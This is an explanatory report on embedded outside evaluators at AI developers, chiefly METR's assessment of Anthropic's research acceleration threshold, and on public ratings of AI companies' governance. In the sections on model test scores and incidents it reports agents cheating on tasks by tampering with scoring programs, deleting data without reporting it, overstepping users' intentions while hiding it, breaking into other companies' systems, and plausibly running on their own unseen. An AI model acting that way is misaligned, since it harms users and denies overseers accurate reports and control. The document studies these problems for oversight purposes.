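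Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A second group of experts would be most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, so the redactions did more harm than they would have if the hidden data had been conclusive.

The evaluators seem to have learned more from the assessment than the company did. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, but Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in documents it published with a model in September. In the 2025 review, however, METR's questions had revealed something Anthropic had missed.

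### The August report and the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company published a second risk report, covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

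METR had read a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure that the acceleration was below 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

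Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out doubts that readers needed to know about. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have spotted the differences between the two versions without seeing both.

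Five days after METR published this review and the acceleration assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what the company told investors before and after.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR staff begin the assessment at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its second risk report |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower improvement of AI models |
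| 29 October | METR staff finish their work on site |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

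Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the first concerns only Mythos 5.2 and the second concerns the future pace of Anthropic's research as a whole. Anthropic based the second on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The order of events suggests that METR may have influenced Anthropic, though the timing does not prove it. The evaluators had said that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold, and the company soon agreed that it had. Anthropic also cited its overall rate of progress, which METR had measured. By then, Ajeya Cotra of METR had publicly concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold, so the company would have faced awkward questions if it had kept denying it.

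But Anthropic was already moving towards the declaration. In August it had privately considered crossing the threshold plausible, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned investors three days before METR published. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and because investors can sue a company that misleads them, its lawyers would have wanted the filing to be up to date even if METR had never visited.

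The early warning to investors doesn't rule out METR's influence, however. METR's staff had finished four days before Anthropic filed it, and Anthropic had to read the assessment before publication to redact it, so the company probably knew METR's main conclusions by then. The two organizations had also been talking for eleven weeks, so the published dates aren't enough to establish who persuaded whom.

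Anthropic's explanation for the declaration could also be correct. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. That is slightly short of a twofold threshold that counts only AI's contribution, so the company would have to rely on its expectations, rather than current evidence, to say it had met the threshold. The margins of error are so wide that both 1.8 and 2 are well within the range of reasonable estimates.

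METR probably led Anthropic to make the declaration somewhat earlier, or made it harder to avoid, but Anthropic would probably have made it before long anyway. METR's effect on what the public knew about the August report is much clearer.

The declaration did not in itself reduce risk. Unlike the capital levels at which bank supervisors must act, the threshold has no legal force. Anthropic set it in a policy the company describes as voluntary, and decides for itself when it has crossed the threshold. On a page updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the version of the policy that took effect in July, so the declaration had not yet led to stricter rules, though it could affect how the company applies the existing ones.

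### Disclosure, safeguards and training

The clearest changes companies have made are to what they disclose. Anthropic corrected its 2025 report after METR's questions and, on METR's recommendation, added a description of the information it had redacted. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and explained how its own review had changed between them. Such records help outsiders see what a company revised, but they don't always explain why the company revised it.

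METR doesn't always find much to change. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, under older terms that allowed the company to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments did not change any of their conclusions.

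There is also some evidence that companies changed their safeguards. Outside tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, listed among METR's *Updates*, found gaps in how the companies monitored their own AI agents, and the companies then fixed some of them. The testers' influence is more plausible here than in the case of the threshold, because they described the weaknesses as new. It is still unknown how much the fixes lowered the chance of serious harm.

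Other improvements happen on a company's own schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal the company set in February to build an internal system for finding weaknesses in the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, while METR's staff were working there. A simple before-and-after comparison of safeguards would wrongly credit METR with a project that began six months before its staff arrived.

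A company's own safety work can also fail for a long time before anyone notices. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers. The company then revised its past assessment of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. An embedded team might have found the gap sooner if it had checked that classifier.

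Changes to the pace or choice of training would matter most, but there is the least evidence that evaluators have caused them. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

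*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's explanation that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz mentions no evaluator's finding as a cause. METR's conclusion that progress had doubled would be a good reason to slow down, but it was not necessarily the company's reason.

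Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before it uses the model for research on making later models more capable. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested a law might require, but it still gives evaluators some time to warn the company before it uses the model to develop a successor. Anthropic could make the wait more useful by promising not to end it while a serious finding remains unresolved.

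The six-week delay is a real setback for Anthropic, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would not cancel out the acceleration METR measured. If a year now brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace, losing six weeks still leaves about 1.8 years' worth. The loss may be smaller, since researchers can keep improving existing models while they wait. Whether the delay reduces risk depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the time and whether its rivals also wait.

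### Why the evaluators' effect is hard to isolate

Researchers could measure the effect of losing thrift supervisors in 1983 because similar thrifts elsewhere kept theirs. AI developers have no such comparison group. METR's pilot study of misalignment risks in early 2026 included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so all four had experience of outside assessment before any evaluators were embedded. OpenAI admitted embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did. According to Amodei, the White House Accord also recommended similar steps across the industry, which makes it less likely that any large developer will remain unaffected.

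Google and Meta could still serve as a rough comparison if they went without embedded teams for longer, but they differ from Anthropic in too many other ways. Anthropic also volunteered to host evaluators. A company that does so is probably more willing than its rivals to delay a model for safety, so a comparison would tend to exaggerate the evaluators' effect. The bias could run the other way if a company admitted evaluators to avoid having to slow down.

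Comparing Anthropic with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because so much else happened in the same few months.

- The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do, and METR's president gave written testimony about it to the US Senate on 30 September.
- Amodei had called for slower progress in September, so Anthropic would have looked hypocritical if it had carried on as before. Amodei attributed this change of mind partly to how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer.
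- Anthropic faced mounting criticism from people who work on AI safety and had once been its closest allies, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports.
- The company had listed its shares less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Their price rose on the news, so investors did not punish it for waiting.

Any of these could have led to the delay without METR, but they are not entirely separate from METR's work. Its staff had been at Anthropic for a month when Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay, and they may have influenced it. Crediting METR with whatever the other causes don't explain would therefore be unreliable too.

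A company's own estimate of risk also doesn't show whether evaluators are helping. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but less confidently, partly because its models did too well on its best tests for those tests to measure further progress. Outside scrutiny and estimated risk were rising together, probably because the models had become more capable. Simple comparisons of banks are misleading for the same reason, since scrutiny and risk can rise together without one causing the other.

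It also matters who inside the company can demand an assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If only managers invite evaluators, they may allow only the assessments whose findings they expect to be acceptable.

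Developers could produce better evidence without waiting for a disaster or a law. Before reading an evaluator's findings, a company could record what it planned to train, when, and with what safeguards, and give the record to someone outside the company. If the plan then changed, outsiders would have a much better idea of why.

Six people can't examine everything at once, so the company and its evaluators could also list projects and choose at random which to examine first. They could then check whether teams examined early fixed more weaknesses than teams still waiting. This comparison would miss any effect on the company as a whole, such as a decision to delay a model, and waiting teams might improve because they knew their turn was coming. But it would test whether evaluators change behaviour at one company, which can't be determined from eleven weeks of work and the order in which events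 happened.

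## Ratings of AI developers' governance

Several outside organizations publish scores for AI developers, whereas bank examiners keep their ratings secret. These organizations rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. They also have no outcome like bank failure to check their scores against, so nobody knows whether a developer with a good score takes less risk.

### Grades from a panel of experts

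The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), grades nine companies. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, test results and news reports. FLI also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and chose their own weights for the indicators. FLI converted the grades to a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas.

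| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

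"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. "Governance and accountability" covers its legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers, and makes up a sixth of the overall score. Management made up about half of a bank's composite rating in practice. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because FLI puts some of what a bank examiner would call management in a separate area for safety frameworks. One example is who is responsible for which risk.

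The panel is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Two of the indicators also measure a company's relations with FLI: whether it answered FLI's survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 petition to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Davies' *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (2025) reports that FLI organized the petition. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy.

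Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes companies that release model weights, because businesses that use those models can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to grading Mistral on controls its customers are supposed to add, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework. When the previous edition came out, OpenAI and Google DeepMind defended their safety work to Davies in general terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported xAI's reply as "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated message.

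FLI acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and can't easily distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little about its safety work. It also finds Chinese companies hard to compare with American ones, which make more voluntary commitments and face different laws.

### Scores for documents and disclosure

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only what companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks, the documents that explain how they will find and limit catastrophic risks, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice and 100% if it handles the practice in an exemplary way (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely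 lacking*, 2025).

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so some of these scores have probably changed. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. On the governance criteria alone, it would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy good governance from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

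These scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They are easier to check than FLI's because Stelling and colleagues give a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, while FLI keeps individual experts' grades confidential. Anthropic comes first in both rankings, but the rankings are not fully independent. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

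A third project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that transparency had fallen. Some of the decline may come from a harder test, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

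Openness and safety can also come apart. A developer could disclose a reckless training run in full, or run a careful one in secret.

### Scores for models instead of companies

Gray Swan, a security company, tests what AI models do but doesn't assess how their developers are run. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, has results from 17 sets of tests. One measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

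| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated | Developer's place in FLI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 3rd |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 7th |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 3rd |

The two Google models are nearly as far apart as the best and worst models in the table, so a company's governance can't fully explain how its models behave. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

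Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its tests cover finished models, so they can't detect a danger that arises during training or a safeguard that the developer forgets to switch on.

### Too few companies to validate a rating

Researchers could validate CAMELS ratings because hundreds of banks failed, but no frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe.

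Suppose that one of seven developers eventually does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) rated exactly seven that summer. A meaningless ranking, such as one drawn from a hat, would put the failed company last one time in seven, or 14% of the time. If two companies failed, there would be 21 possible pairs, so a meaningless ranking would put both at the bottom one time in 21, or just under 5%. In general, with *n* companies and *k* failures, the chance is

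*k*! × (*n* − *k*)! / *n*!

After one failure, even a perfect prediction would not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. After two, a perfect prediction would barely meet it, and a slightly imperfect one would not. For example, if the two companies that failed had been ranked last and third from last, a random ranking would have done at least that well two times in 21, or almost 10% of the time.

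The more ratings there are, the more likely it is that at least one will have ranked a failed company last by chance. If three organizations independently ranked seven companies at random and one company later failed, the chance that at least one of them had put that company last would be 1 − (6/7)³, or 37%. An organization that had done so would probably appear to have foreseen the failure.

Rankings also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of FLI's index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A fair test would have to specify in advance which edition to use and how long after it a failure still counts.

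Even with more failures, differences in how capable the companies' models are would confound the comparison. DeepSeek is near the bottom of FLI's index, but it had no model among the ten most capable when FLI chose the companies. A badly run developer with weaker models may be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a well-run company at the frontier, so a test that ignored capability might find that better governance predicts more catastrophes.

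### Incidents, promises and risk reports

Researchers could instead check ratings against smaller incidents, which are more common than catastrophes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it hid. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped and hid something.

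By this measure, FLI's two highest-ranked companies have done badly. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. But these developers have some of the most capable agents, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident.

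Incident counts also depend on how honestly developers disclose incidents. Suppose one developer discloses 8 of its 10 incidents and another discloses 4 of its 20. The second would look twice as safe despite having had twice as many incidents. OpenAI, for example, apparently knew for months before the public did that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

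Broken promises are another candidate, but people often disagree about whether a company has broken one. In 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" over a late safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company replied that it was keeping its public commitments (Fortune, 2025). Vague wording makes such disputes hard to settle. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

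Counting broken promises would also favour companies that promise little or drop their pledges before breaking them. FLI's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This may produce some clear rulings, but it could also encourage developers to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

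The accuracy of a company's own risk reports is probably the best substitute. One report may contain dozens of statements that an evaluator with access to the underlying data can check, such as how many training runs the company monitored. If an evaluator found 5 errors among 50 such statements at one developer and 15 among 50 at another, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20, assuming the errors are independent. Two reports could therefore provide stronger evidence than a catastrophe. METR has shown that the method can work by comparing the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. A company can describe a serious danger correctly and still proceed, so accurate reports don't guarantee safety, but managers who misjudge their own risks are unlikely to control them well.

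### Ticking boxes

Raters hope that companies will improve their practices to get better scores. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark has a motive to believe this, but more than half of the companies answered the latest survey, after showing little interest at first.

Companies may also improve their scores without changing much else. Under SaferAI's criteria, the easiest way to gain marks is to add paragraphs to a framework. FLI's reviewers similarly found that companies' treatment of whistleblowers did not always match their written policies. Meta had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company. The reviewers thought that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba also differed from the policy.

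Giving experts discretion over the weights, as FLI does, makes a score harder to game because a company can't be sure which improvements will count. But part of the score then depends on who the experts are, just as part of a bank's rating depends on the examiner. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes the tests harder for outsiders to criticize.

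A policy adopted only to improve a rating can still be useful. By June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, and an employee at another developer would be better off with an imperfect policy than with none. But readers may mistake a higher score for lower risk.

### Whether it is too early to verify anything

Cotra thinks it is too early to ask evaluators to verify and audit companies' safety claims. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish the results of behavioural tests on their models, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests. Predictions even a few months ahead are uncertain, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

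In her view, evaluators and companies first need to produce and publish far more evidence about the risk and about how well current precautions work. Companies could then copy what works for their rivals, which they can rarely learn privately because sharing details with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists could also join the debate. Their incentives are different because a catastrophe would harm them, but they would benefit less from faster progress than the companies' employees would. Common standards could follow, and evaluators could check companies against them.

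The lack of an agreed standard is a serious problem for governance ratings. A bank examiner who gives a poor score for capital can refer to accounting rules and a required minimum, but someone who gives a developer a D for existential safety has no agreed measure of what a C would require. Cotra works for METR, which would carry out some of the investigations she recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on who does them.

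Evaluators can already check whether a company tested a model before its staff used it, or whether it fixed a known fault by the date it promised. Bank examiners used the CAMELS scale for years before researchers could tell how well it predicted bank failure, which they could do only because the agencies had kept the old ratings. A crude score for AI developers recorded now might also be useful later, provided nobody treats it as proof of safety in the meantime.

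### What only an embedded team could rate

An outside rater can read a company's policies, but an embedded team with enough access could find out whether people follow them.

| Question | What an outside rater can use | What an embedded team could use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company act on warnings? | Its published policy | The dates of internal warnings and fixes |
| Does it test models before staff rely on them? | Its own statements | Records of when testing ended and use began |
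| Can staff safely raise concerns? | Whistleblower policies, news reports and lawsuits | Interviews across several teams |
| Are its risk reports accurate? | The published version | Earlier drafts and the underlying data |

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed when its external testing took place relative to internal use. An outside rater therefore can't tell whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals or only more candid, whereas a team with access to each company's records could compare them. FLI also says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely publish this.

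Inside access has already produced findings about risk that outsiders could not have reached. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the companies it studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing. This conclusion concerns the models and how the companies monitor them. An embedded team could report such judgments separately from its opinion of the managers, so that readers could tell a well-run company with dangerous models from a badly run one with weak models.

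The current agreements don't allow all of this. Apollo Research, for example, would struggle to judge whether OpenAI's staff feel able to raise concerns, because OpenAI decides which staff Apollo can speak to freely.

If different evaluators rated each company, readers couldn't tell whether a low rating meant a worse developer or a stricter evaluator. METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, could reduce this problem by rating them on the same scale. Two teams could also rate the same developer separately, as state and federal examiners sometimes do with banks, and publish how often they disagreed.
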